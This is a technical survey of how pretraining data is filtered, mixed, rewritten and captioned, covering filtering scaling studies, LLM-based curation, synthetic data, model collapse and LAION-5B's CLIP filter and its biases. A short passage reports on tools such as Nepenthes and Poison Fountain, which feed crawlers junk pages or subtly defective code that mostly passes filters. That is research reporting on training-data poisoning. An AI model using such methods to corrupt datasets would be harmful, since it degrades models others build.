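### Better models or faster training

Filtered data still produces better models for the same amount of computation, as results from DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Messmer and colleagues show. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) addresses the objection that strict filters leave too little text. It found that repeating a strictly filtered dataset several times could beat a single pass through a larger, loosely filtered one.

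These comparisons hold the amount of training fixed, so they can't show whether filtering improves the best result that training can eventually reach or only lets a model reach the same result with less data. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects, calling the first advancement and the second acceleration.

The argument starts from the fact that training minimizes a model's average error on its training data. If the text that matters to the developer (the target) has the same make-up as the training data, the same model is best for both. With unlimited training, no choice or reweighting of pages can then improve the end result. Better selection can help only by narrowing a gap between the training data and the target.

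To estimate this gap before doing elaborate filtering, the researchers train one model on the unfiltered data. They calculate the difference between its error on the target and its error on the unfiltered data, then subtract the same difference for a separate reference model, because some texts are harder for any model to predict. They call the result Δ. If Δ is near zero, this suggests that filtering will only save time, though Δ can miss some kinds of gap.

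The team tested the idea with models of 160 million parameters, trained on web pages, books, papers, code and other text. They compared equal shares of each source with mixtures chosen by five published methods (lower perplexity is better):

| Target | Δ | Perplexity, equal shares | Perplexity, five chosen mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, equally weighted | 0.076 | 19.7 | 19.7–20.2 |
| Common Crawl pages, left out of the training data | 0.468 | 49.2 | 40.2–41.1 |
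| All sources, but only 300 million tokens to train on | 0.649 | 28.6 | 26.0–28.2 |

In the first case, one of the methods led by 3.5 points partway through training but then lost its lead. In the second, the chosen mixtures used more of C4's web pages and stayed ahead to the end. In the third, small sources ran out and had to be repeated, so the model began to memorize them, and the better mixtures used them less. The pattern held when the researchers tried one of the methods on models with 1.1 billion parameters.

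In an experiment on selecting individual texts, a method called BLADE chose 60 percent of a collection of mathematical web pages. When its target was more pages from the same collection, a model trained on the selection averaged 17.5 percent on eight benchmarks, about the same as the 17.2 percent from using all the pages. When the target was a set of worked mathematics problems, the same method applied to the same collection raised the average to 31.3 percent.

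Benchmarks are very unlike the average web page, so quality filters can bring training data closer to them. By this reasoning, a filter can permanently raise a model's benchmark scores but may do little for a model meant to handle unfiltered web text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, doubt that even this advantage lasts. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of it. They trained models of many sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data for as long as it helped, and measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic dataset. Small models did better with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained long enough, did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of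 the filtered versions.

Large models tolerated junk well. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model usually did better when extra web documents with all their words in random order were added to its training data. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

The two papers make different assumptions about the model, which may explain why they seem to disagree about what happens when training has no limit. Wang and colleagues base their theory on a very simple model that can draw only one boundary between two classes, so misleading examples always shift that boundary away from where it should be. A large language model can probably learn to predict spam and textbooks separately. Mohri and colleagues also compare datasets of fixed size, and the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens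 to train on repeatedly.

Developers currently train models with far less computation than it would take for filtering to stop helping. Mohri and colleagues estimate that DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens could become better than a filtered version at about 10^30 FLOPs, roughly a million times the computation used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model.

Instead of discarding all lower-quality pages, developers can loosen the filter or keep the weaker pages and label them. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that when the top 1 percent of pages is a small pool, loosening the filter works better than repeating that pool. With larger pools, the difference between quality levels nearly disappears. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), each training text carries a quality tag. Models trained with the tagged lower tiers included did better than models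 trained only on the top tiers, and their lead grew with more computation.

### Choosing a mixture

A developer can sample low-scoring pages less often instead of discarding them, as Marin's data pipeline, Datakit, does. According to Held, the team began with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication across the whole collection removed 2.33 billion documents. The pipeline then sorted the rest into 40 topics and five quality bands, for a total of 200 buckets. The quality bands have separate cut-offs for prose, mathematics and code, so computer programs aren't ranked against essays.

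The mixture is then a list of 200 sampling weights, one per bucket. Like Olmo 3's developers, the team chose these weights by testing small models, just over 1,000 of them. The team fitted a regression, a formula that predicts benchmark results from the weights, and used it to search for the best weights, including among combinations that no model had been trained on.

A simplified version with two kinds of text shows what such a formula does. Let *w*₁ be the share of general web pages and *w*₂ the share of mathematics pages. For each test, the regression finds numbers *c*, *a*₁ and *a*₂ so that

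*predicted error* = *c* + exp(*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂)

A negative *a* means that more of that text lowers the error. Suppose *c* is 0.5 for both of two tests. The mathematics test has *a*₁ = 0.1 and *a*₂ = −1.5, and the common-sense test has *a*₁ = −0.5 and *a*₂ = 0.4. The predictions for two mixtures are then:

| | 95% web, 5% mathematics | 80% web, 20% mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test | 1.52 | 1.30 |
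| Common-sense test | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| Average of the two | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| Average with three such common-sense tests | 1.23 | 1.25 |

The second mixture wins when there is one common-sense test and one mathematics test. The first wins when there are three common-sense tests for every mathematics test. The pages and their quality scores are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the tests has a large influence on what the model is trained on.

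In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) used formulas of this kind to develop the mixture for Olmo 3. Their list had 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense knowledge. They also found that rankings of mixtures from models with at least 15 million parameters closely matched those from a billion-parameter model, with a correlation above 0.89. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. The number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of buckets. The researchers settled on three times the number of buckets, plus three, which would mean 603 models for Marin's 200 buckets.

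The formula has to limit repetition. Otherwise, it may assign a large share of the training mix to an excellent but tiny source, and the full-sized model would then train on the same pages dozens of times. The small models don't reveal this problem because they train on too few tokens to exhaust the source.

In a test with 64 kinds of text, Chen and colleagues' best reused mixture matched the final results of sampling every source in proportion to its size, using about a third as many training steps. Developers can also optimize a mixture for a single field, such as the social sciences. Nvidia's *CLIMB*, a similar method that groups pages by their embeddings, improved results by 5 percent over random sampling when used this way.

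The mixture weights can change during training. Godey and colleagues planned six successive mixtures, starting with 70 to 80 percent web text and moving towards instructions, synthetic text and mathematics. Marin's largest model, with 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Dial's chart of the run shows two changes of mixture.

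## Language models that select and rewrite the data

A quality classifier can only accept or reject a page as the extractor left it. It can't restore the table of rising times that the extractor dropped from the bread thread, or remove the cookie notice below a good answer. A language model that works from the page's HTML can do both, and developers have begun to use such models for extraction and filtering. They then define good data with written instructions instead of example texts.

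A cautious version of this uses the model only to select text. *AICC* (2025) describes a program that splits a page into blocks, removes most of the formatting codes and passes the blocks to a language model with 600 million parameters. The model labels each block as content or boilerplate, and the program copies the content blocks from the original page. The model therefore can't reword a paragraph, though it may omit one by mistake. The resulting corpus has 7.3 trillion tokens.

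### A written standard

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extractor and the filters with one language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a specification that describes useful training data in ordinary language. It either turns the page into training text or discards it.

Liang's method keeps more text than older ones. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, it produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

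Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the results and measured their error in bits per byte:

*bits per byte* = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *B* is the length of the test text in bytes and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split words into tokens differently. The new data lowered this error by up to 12.9 percent compared with DCLM and Nemotron-CC. A drop of that size would take a model from 0.80 bits per byte to about 0.70. At an average of 4.5 bytes per token, the model's uncertainty would fall from that of a choice among about 12 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 9. The improvement could come from cleaner text, a larger supply of fresh text, or both.

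Running a large language model on billions of pages would be very expensive, so Liang trained a cascade of small models to imitate it. The cascade consists of a fastText classifier, a 26-million-parameter network and a 68-million-parameter version of BERT, a type of model that developers mostly use for labeling text. In a typical cascade, the model that needs the least compute handles the easy cases and passes the rest on.

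The cascade matched the language model's decision to keep or discard a page 94.6 percent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many pages the language model discarded. If it discarded nine in ten, a filter that discarded everything would have matched it 90 percent of the time. The training results are stronger evidence. With the cascade, the lowest error that the two larger models reached fell by another 5.3 to 9.1 percent. It is odd that the cascade did better than the model it copies, but a filter that needs less compute can process more pages and so supply more fresh text.

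Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, larger than FineWeb and almost three times the size of Nemotron-CC. The cascade's models are too small to write fluent prose, so Atlantic-CC presumably consists of passages selected from web pages without rewording.

The specification sets the standard for good data, as Reddit votes did for DCLM. People can read it and object to a particular sentence, which is hard to do with a classifier's learned weights. But a model still has to interpret it, and Llama graded encyclopedic style generously, which suggests that a model can apply a written standard differently from the people who wrote it.

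Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, spell out such a standard in more detail. They split documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters decides whether to drop each chunk, leave it alone or clean it. Cleaning can involve up to three operations:

- deleting whole lines, such as advertisements and menus
- repairing tables, formulas, grammar and layout without changing the meaning
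- adding explanations and related knowledge to make the text more educational

To train this model, the team had a much larger model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family rate chunks from 0 to 5. The larger model marked a chunk for dropping only if it scored below 2, meaning that nothing in it was worth saving. FineWeb-Edu used a cutoff of 3 on a different 0-to-5 scale. The larger model also proposed operations for the remaining chunks, which the team tried out. They removed a rewriting step from the plan if it changed almost nothing or repeatedly lost information or invented facts.

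Models trained on the cleaned text had the best average score on 11 benchmarks at all three sizes tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The method also used less computation than putting every chunk through the same series of steps.

Coding agents can also choose the selection method. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave several agents a pool of 665,000 training examples with images and text. In each of ten rounds, an agent picked 10,000 examples, and a fixed program trained a model on them and returned the model's scores on eight benchmarks to the agent. The best agent, Claude Code, reached an average score of 33.7, compared with 31.9 for random selection and 33.3 for the better of two published methods.

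The agents mostly made small adjustments. In one session, the agent used the same kind of method in eight of the ten rounds, usually with slightly different shares of each source. When the researchers required an agent to cite and adapt a published method in every round, it found a combination that beat the published methods with a tenth of their data. But the agents were trying to raise the average benchmark score, so this kind of automation could strengthen the drift towards exam-like text.

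### Rewriting pages for Nemotron-CC

Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to generate Nemotron-CC's 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, and they treated low-scoring and high-scoring pages differently.

Low-scoring pages had more errors and clutter, so the model rewrote them once, in the style of Wikipedia. High-scoring pages were already well written. The team wanted more text from them without repeating them word for word, and had the model produce up to five versions:

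| Source | What the model wrote | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring pages, 403 billion tokens | Wikipedia-style version | 336.3 |
| High-scoring pages, 451 billion tokens | Wikipedia-style version | 372.9 |
| | Questions and answers | 499.5 |
| | Concise version | 157.6 |
| | Passage with only the page's knowledge | 303.6 |
| | List of key facts | 203.2 |

The low-scoring pages shrank by about a sixth, while the high-scoring ones yielded 3.4 synthetic tokens for every original token. If the bread thread had a low score, the dataset would gain a short encyclopedic passage on why dough fails to rise. If it had a high score, the dataset could also gain a list of water temperatures and a multiple-choice question about yeast. Some of the dataset's advantage on MMLU may come from training on such questions.

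Su and colleagues lacked the time and computing power to rewrite the medium-scoring pages. NVIDIA's later recipe, described in its guide *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, generates synthetic text only from pages in the top two of the 20 quality groups.

### How much synthetic text helps

Rewriting uses computation that could otherwise go into training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, add up both costs:

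*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*

*N* is the number of parameters in the new model, *D* the number of training tokens, *N*ᵣ the number of parameters in the rewriter and *R* the share of training tokens that are rewritten. The factor of 4 comes from two operations per parameter for each token the rewriter reads and two for each token it writes. Suppose a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters produces 30 percent of the training text. The rewriting takes 13 percent more compute than training a new model with 300 million parameters, but only 1.5 percent as much as training one with 22 billion.

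The best share of rewritten text should therefore rise with the compute budget, and Roberts and colleagues found that it did. They trained many small models on FineWeb-Edu mixed with text rewritten as tutorials, tables, FAQs and mathematical explanations. For predicting general text, the estimated best share rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 32 percent at 10^22. They then trained four models at the larger budget, with shares of 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent, and the one with 32 percent did best.

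For mathematics and code, the estimated best share of rewrites was 100 percent. Training on rewrites alone lowered the error on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte. FineWeb-Edu has relatively little good material on either subject, while the rewriter, SmolLM2, was trained on specialized collections. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from knowledge that SmolLM2 gained from those collections and passed on in its rewrites.

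The new model was better than its rewriter at predicting 10 of 16 kinds of text, after about a tenth as much training computation. These are some of the results in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Test text | No rewrites | 32% rewrites | The rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Tweets, including African American English | 2.591 | 2.453 | 2.455 |
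| 4chan | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Adding tutorials and tables did not make the model worse at predicting tweets or forum posts. But the comparison starts from FineWeb-Edu, whose filter had already removed most informal writing. All the models were also far worse at predicting tweets than Wikipedia text.

Rewriting also helps when real text is scarce. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on only 5 billion tokens of real text, then trained a new model of the same size on the rewriter's output. At every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than the best model trained by repeating the real text, even though the rewriter had learned from no other text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model learns how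 documents in a collection relate to one another and then writes new ones. This also worked better than repetition in tests with 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens.

The best share of synthetic text depends on its type. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports about 30 percent for rephrased web pages at every scale tested. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 percent for small models to 30 percent for larger ones, the opposite of the trend that Roberts and colleagues found. For newly written textbook-style material, it was often below 5 percent in the smaller experiments. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 percent for one with 6 billion, but 25 percent was the highest share tried with the larger model, so the best share could be higher.

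Training a model only on rewritten text can make it worse at some tasks. Huang and colleagues tested two published rewriting methods this way and found that both mostly raised scores on tests of knowledge, such as ARC and MMLU, but often lowered them on tests of language understanding, such as HellaSwag. They suspect that rewritten text is less varied and that breaking prose into structured formats disrupts its reasoning. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, writes that there is "no silver bullet" for synthetic data and that making it work for larger models is even harder.

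### What a rewriter adds and removes

Rewriting usually shortens a text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the average document in DCLM, partly because the output was limited to 1,024 tokens. Su and colleagues noticed that their model left out more detail when rewriting longer passages, so they split pages into segments, of at most 512 tokens for the Wikipedia style, and told the model to preserve facts and numbers.

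Rewriting also changes the writer's voice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of personal stories before and after models from three companies rewrote them. The rewrites had fewer first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of"), longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Instructions to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. Transcripts of spoken memories changed most, then informal stories from Reddit, then more formal recollections. Contractions such as "don't" became rarer in the transcripts but slightly more common in the formal recollections, so the models seem to move all the stories towards one middle style.

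*CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, found that the models shortened the texts by an average of 5 to 37 percent. They also made the tone of the English arguments more negative and that of a set of German ones much more positive, though nobody had asked them to change the tone.

These experiments used stories and arguments, and a pretraining pipeline may use other models and prompts. No one seems to have published comparable measurements for the large rewritten datasets, such as how much dialect or how many hedges they lose. A rewriter could easily turn "my guess is that your yeast was dead" into "dead yeast prevents dough from rising". The new sentence is true, but a reader can no longer tell that someone was guessing about a particular loaf.

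Errors are easier to look for, because a program can compare the rewrite with the original. While preparing their training examples, Huang and colleagues used a language model to check rewrites for invented facts and lost information, and allowed up to five retries. The checking model can also make mistakes, and checking is harder when the rewriter is supposed to add knowledge that the source doesn't contain. No one seems to have measured how often rewriters introduce opinions into pretraining data, although models can pass on traits through the text they write.

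### Machine-written text in the crawl

Developers who never rewrite a page still collect machine-written text from the web. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the newest ones as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the figure covers only new articles, not forums, shops or older pages. No reliable estimate exists for the web as a whole. AI writing has also spread well beyond marketing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives an estimate that models generated 21 percent of the peer reviews at a major academic conference.

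Text that people write with a model's help is even harder to count, and it may reveal less about its authors. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, cites evidence from Reddit that language model use correlates with less variety in style and fewer clues to a writer's personality and background.

Some machine-generated pages are meant to damage training data. Site owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of such pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found 53 pages from one maze in four Common Crawl archives from 2025. One of them was also in FineWeb, about as many as the researchers expected, because the archive it came from held 34 of the pages and 3 percent of maze pages passed when they reproduced FineWeb's filters.

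Faulty code gets through filters much more easily. Another tool, Poison Fountain, feeds crawlers normal-looking code, 93.6 percent of which passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open project for code models. The researchers found defects in 66.5 percent of the samples they audited. Filters that judge how text looks can catch nonsense, but developers have to test code or know where it came from to catch a plausible bug.

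### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose, for example, that a model learns only the average and the variance (a measure of spread) of people's heights from 100 measurements. It then generates 100 heights, and the next model learns from those alone. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so the variance shrinks by an average of 1 percent per generation. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent of the original, and the data include almost no very tall or very short people.

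In *Nature* in 2024, a team led by Ilia Shumailov showed that language models can deteriorate when they are trained on other models' output. The team trained a small model from Meta on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. When the team kept 10 percent of the original text in every generation, the models became only slightly worse.

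Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, they compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. If the first model's error is *e*, the error after *n* generations is

replacing: *n* × *e*

adding: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *e*

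After ten generations, the error is 10*e* with replacement and 1.55*e* with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65*e*, no matter how many generations follow. Experiments with small language models followed the same pattern.

Rephrasing also carries less risk than Shumailov's experiment suggests, because the rewriter takes new information from a real page each time. Huang and colleagues still list collapse among the dangers of synthetic data. The formula for accumulation covers average error, which can stay low while rare dialects and unusual opinions fade. It also assumes that developers still have the original human text, but a new crawl has no labels showing which pages people wrote.

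Old archives are a partial solution. Roberts and colleagues used only pages crawled before 2023, when machine-written text was much rarer. But a model trained only on such pages would have no information about the past four years.

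## Image datasets and the caption-matching filter

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and paying people to write billions of captions would be too expensive. MS-COCO, a well-known dataset captioned by hand, has only 330,000 image-text pairs. For CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well a text fits an image, OpenAI instead collected 400 million pairs from the web. OpenAI released the model but not the data.

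LAION, a German nonprofit founded that year by a high school teacher, set out to build a public substitute. In 2022 it released its second large dataset, LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion pairs. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it, including LAION-Aesthetics, a subset selected for predicted visual appeal.

### From image tags to 5.85 billion pairs

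A web page includes a picture through an image tag in its HTML code. The tag gives the picture's address and sometimes an alt text, which is a short text to use when a browser can't show the picture. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they turned these tags into a dataset:

1. A program went through Common Crawl's metadata files and collected every image tag with an alt text.
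2. CLD3, a language identifier from Google, sorted the texts into English, other languages and no clear language.
3. About 300 small rented servers downloaded the pictures, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion pictures take four to six months.
4. The team dropped texts of fewer than 5 characters, image files under 5 kilobytes and duplicates.
5. CLIP scored how well each remaining picture and text matched, and the team dropped the pairs below a threshold.

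The caption-matching filter for LAION-5B removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidate image-caption pairs. The remaining pairs include 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in other languages and 1.27 billion with captions in no clear language, many of which are names of products and places. LAION publishes the links and captions but not the pictures, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the pictures from the links.

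No one has looked through all the pictures in LAION-5B. At one second per picture, it would take 781 years of full-time work, according to *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's March 2024 investigation of the dataset.

### What alt text describes

Alt text exists mainly for people with impaired vision, whose screen readers speak it aloud. Search engines also use it to index pictures, so site owners have a commercial reason to write it. Fewer than 40 percent of pictures on the web have any, and the rest could never enter LAION-5B. Buschek and Thorp counted the pairs from three sites that supply a lot of it:

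| Site | Pairs in LAION-5B | Where the alt text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, for collecting and sharing pictures | almost 155 million | Users, because the site makes its captions from it |
| Shopify, which hosts online shops | 140 million | Sellers, often with search rankings in mind |
| SlidePlayer, for sharing presentations | 72 million | Apparently the site itself, which copies the text on each slide |

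The three sites together supply about 6 percent of the dataset. One caption in LAION-5B reads "Blue Beach Umbrellas, Point Of Rocks, Crescent Beach, Siesta Key - Spiral Notebook". It names the scene and the place accurately, but it was written to sell a notebook. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that other alt texts are search engine spam or incoherent lists of keywords.

### The CLIP score

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that does the same for a text. During training, OpenAI's program took a batch of pairs and adjusted both networks so that each picture's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from the other captions'. The CLIP score measures this agreement in direction as cosine similarity:

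*score* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A program computes *a* · *b* by multiplying the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adding up the results. |*a*| and |*b*| are the embeddings' lengths. The score is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

Suppose a photo of a loaf has the embedding (2, 3, 6), the caption "Sourdough loaf on a wooden board" has (6, −3, 2) and the caption "Free shipping this week" has (3, 6, −2). All three embeddings have a length of 7. The first caption scores (12 − 9 + 12) / 49 = 0.31 and the second scores (6 + 18 − 12) / 49 = 0.24. LAION's thresholds were 0.28 for English and 0.26 for all other texts, so the filter would keep the photo with the first caption and drop it with the second.

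CLIP's training taught it only to rank the right caption above the wrong ones, not to give a good match any particular score, so a good match can have a score this far below the maximum of 1. The scale also differs between versions of CLIP. In one large collection of image-caption pairs, the cutoff for the best-scoring 30 percent was 0.281 with the small version that LAION used and 0.243 with a larger one.

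The score also doesn't measure how useful a caption is. A shop's product title usually matches its photo well, but if the retired fisherman posted a picture of his boat with the caption "The last good summer", the pair would probably fail the filter.

### Pairs near the cut-off and at the top

Buschek and Thorp found that 16 percent of the pairs in LAION-5B passed with scores within 0.01 of the cut-off. Raising the thresholds by 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, more than twice the number OpenAI used to train CLIP. LAION had made a larger change than that between its two datasets, and the threshold for the earlier one, LAION-400M, was 0.30.

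At the other end, only 22,645 pairs scored above 0.5, or about one in 258,000. Buschek and Thorp looked at pairs above 0.46 and found mostly pictures with their own caption written in them, such as a slide whose title is also its alt text. CLIP can match such a pair by reading the words in the picture, so another model may learn little from it about what things look like.

Later filters target these pictures. One method removes a picture if it contains five consecutive characters of its caption. *T-MARS* (2023) describes an alternative that needs less computation, which covers up any text in the picture before computing the CLIP score. The rest of the picture then has to match the caption.

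### Thirty-four million captions in Luxembourgish

CLD3 labeled 34,270,773 of LAION-5B's captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. That would be 114 captions per speaker, while Swahili has one caption for every 35 speakers. In Common Crawl, only about 53,500 pages have the Luxembourgish label. Buschek and Thorp looked at a set of the image-caption pairs labeled Luxembourgish and found that most of the captions were in English or another language rather than Luxembourgish.

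They couldn't explain why the errors fell on Luxembourgish. The language of the captions is certainly hard to identify, because captions in the multilingual part of the dataset average 52 characters and include many brand names and model numbers. LAION had put texts with uncertain labels into a separate group, so CLD3 must have assigned the Luxembourgish label to these captions with fairly high confidence. Anyone who used the label to train a model on Luxembourgish captions would have got mostly other languages.

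### Illegal images and the withdrawal

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. They had searched partly by comparing digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline that month.

LAION had tried to remove illegal images using CLIP embeddings. It had also trained a classifier to tag sexual content so that users could filter it out of the dataset, but the classifier had missed some of the abuse images. In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organizations and the Stanford researchers. The cleanup couldn't change copies that others had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

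### Testing the circularity claim

Buschek and Thorp argue that datasets like LAION-5B are circular, with "models on top of models". One model selects the data for the next and passes on its blind spots. As evidence, they note that OpenAI hasn't disclosed CLIP's training data. They also write that LAION set its thresholds by training a model on a sample of the data and testing it on benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures sorted into 1,000 categories.

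According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI has revealed only that it collected CLIP's data by searching for image-text pairs matching about 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each.

Their account of the thresholds conflicts with LAION's. Beaumont (2022) writes in *LAION-5B*, the dataset's announcement, that the team chose them "based on human inspection of the test results". For the earlier dataset, Schuhmann (2021) writes in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that the team tried several values and had people judge how well the texts fit the pictures. Values of 0.28 or 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases", but the team settled on 0.30. LAION used ImageNet afterwards, to check models trained on the finished data. The team therefore seems to have set the cut-off for a billion pairs by having people look at examples, and neither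 announcement gives the number of people or examples.

ImageNet had much more influence on a later dataset. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a competition like the one DCLM later held for text, but with CLIP-type models. Its pool, CommonPool, has 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. The researchers had already removed explicit material, which made up about 19 percent of the downloaded pairs, and pictures that closely resembled test images.

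The DataComp team's best filter kept an image-caption pair only if it was in the top 30 percent by CLIP score and its image resembled one from ImageNet. To check the resemblance, the team sorted the images into 100,000 groups by embedding and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. The resulting dataset is called DataComp-1B.

| Filter applied to CommonPool | Pairs kept (billions) | ImageNet accuracy | Average of 38 tests |
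|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 72.3% | 62.1 |
| LAION's rule for English | 1.3 | 75.5% | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 | 76.4% | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 | 79.2% | 66.3 |
| Data filtering network, top 15% | 1.9 | 81.4% | 66.9 |

The resemblance rule raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2.8 points but the average by only 1.3. In this case, the benchmark was used both to help choose the data and to measure the result.

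The table also shows that a model can outperform the filter that selected its training data. OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size scores 75.5 percent on ImageNet, less than the model trained on DataComp-1B, even though CLIP did much of the filtering for that dataset.

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) tested whether the selection requires OpenAI's model. They trained a replacement on three public collections of captioned pictures and used both models to filter a pool of 1.28 billion pairs. A model trained on the pairs the replacement selected reached 59.1 percent on ImageNet, compared with 57.8 percent for one trained on the pairs OpenAI's model selected. An effective filter can therefore be trained without OpenAI's undisclosed data.

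A replacement filter still has to be trained on good pairs. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from a cleaned public collection and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered web pairs. Even a small share of unfiltered pairs made the model a much worse filter, although its ImageNet accuracy fell only gradually. Some models with ImageNet accuracy 30 percent below that of OpenAI's CLIP were just as good at filtering, so how well a model recognizes objects is apparently a poor predictor of how well it filters data.

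Their best filter, in the last row of the table, was trained on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions. It started from OpenAI's parameters and had extra training on ImageNet and two captioned collections. In smaller tests, starting from OpenAI's parameters added only 0.4 points on ImageNet. The extra training added 5.4 points on ImageNet but just one point on the average.

So the process is circular, but less strictly than Buschek and Thorp suggest. Developers can replace any model in the chain with a better one, but they still need a smaller collection that someone considered good, which serves the same purpose as a reference set does for text. These experiments all tested models that recognize or retrieve images, and a filter that works well for such models may not be the best for one that generates images.

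### Whom the CLIP filter excludes

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined which image-text pairs a CLIP filter keeps. They took a sample of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, kept the top 30 percent by CLIP score and compared pass rates for different kinds of pairs.

English captions passed the filter more often than captions in other languages. They made up 35.5 percent of a random subsample, and 48 percent of them passed. Since the overall pass rate was 30 percent, English must make up about 57 percent of the filtered data, and only about 20 percent of captions in other languages must have passed. This is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. LAION's losses may have been different because it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a lower threshold for other languages. Hong and colleagues also found lower pass rates for websites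 from non-Western countries, and the gap sometimes remained when they compared only English captions.

The results for groups of people are more mixed:

- **Identity words.** Captions with words like "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61 percent of the time.
- **Gender and age.** Amazon's face analysis software found a single face in about 11,000 of 100,000 pictures. It labeled 42.1 percent more of them male than female before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards. Among people under 20, however, pictures labeled female passed more often.
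- **Race.** The researchers grouped the same pictures by how closely CLIP's embeddings matched those of reference photos. Pictures grouped with Black faces passed most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian faces.

Pairs whose captions mentioned women therefore did well, but pairs in which software detected women's faces did worse. The two measures cover different pairs, and CLIP tends to give high scores to captions that name the person in the picture. Captions containing some words also passed more often when they fit a gender stereotype. Captions with "technology" or "career" did better if they also mentioned a man, and captions with "queen" did better if they mentioned a woman.

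The researchers caution that software estimated the gender, age and race of the people in the pictures, and that it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The pass rates also don't prove that CLIP scores otherwise identical pairs differently, because websites about one group may have better alt text than those about another.

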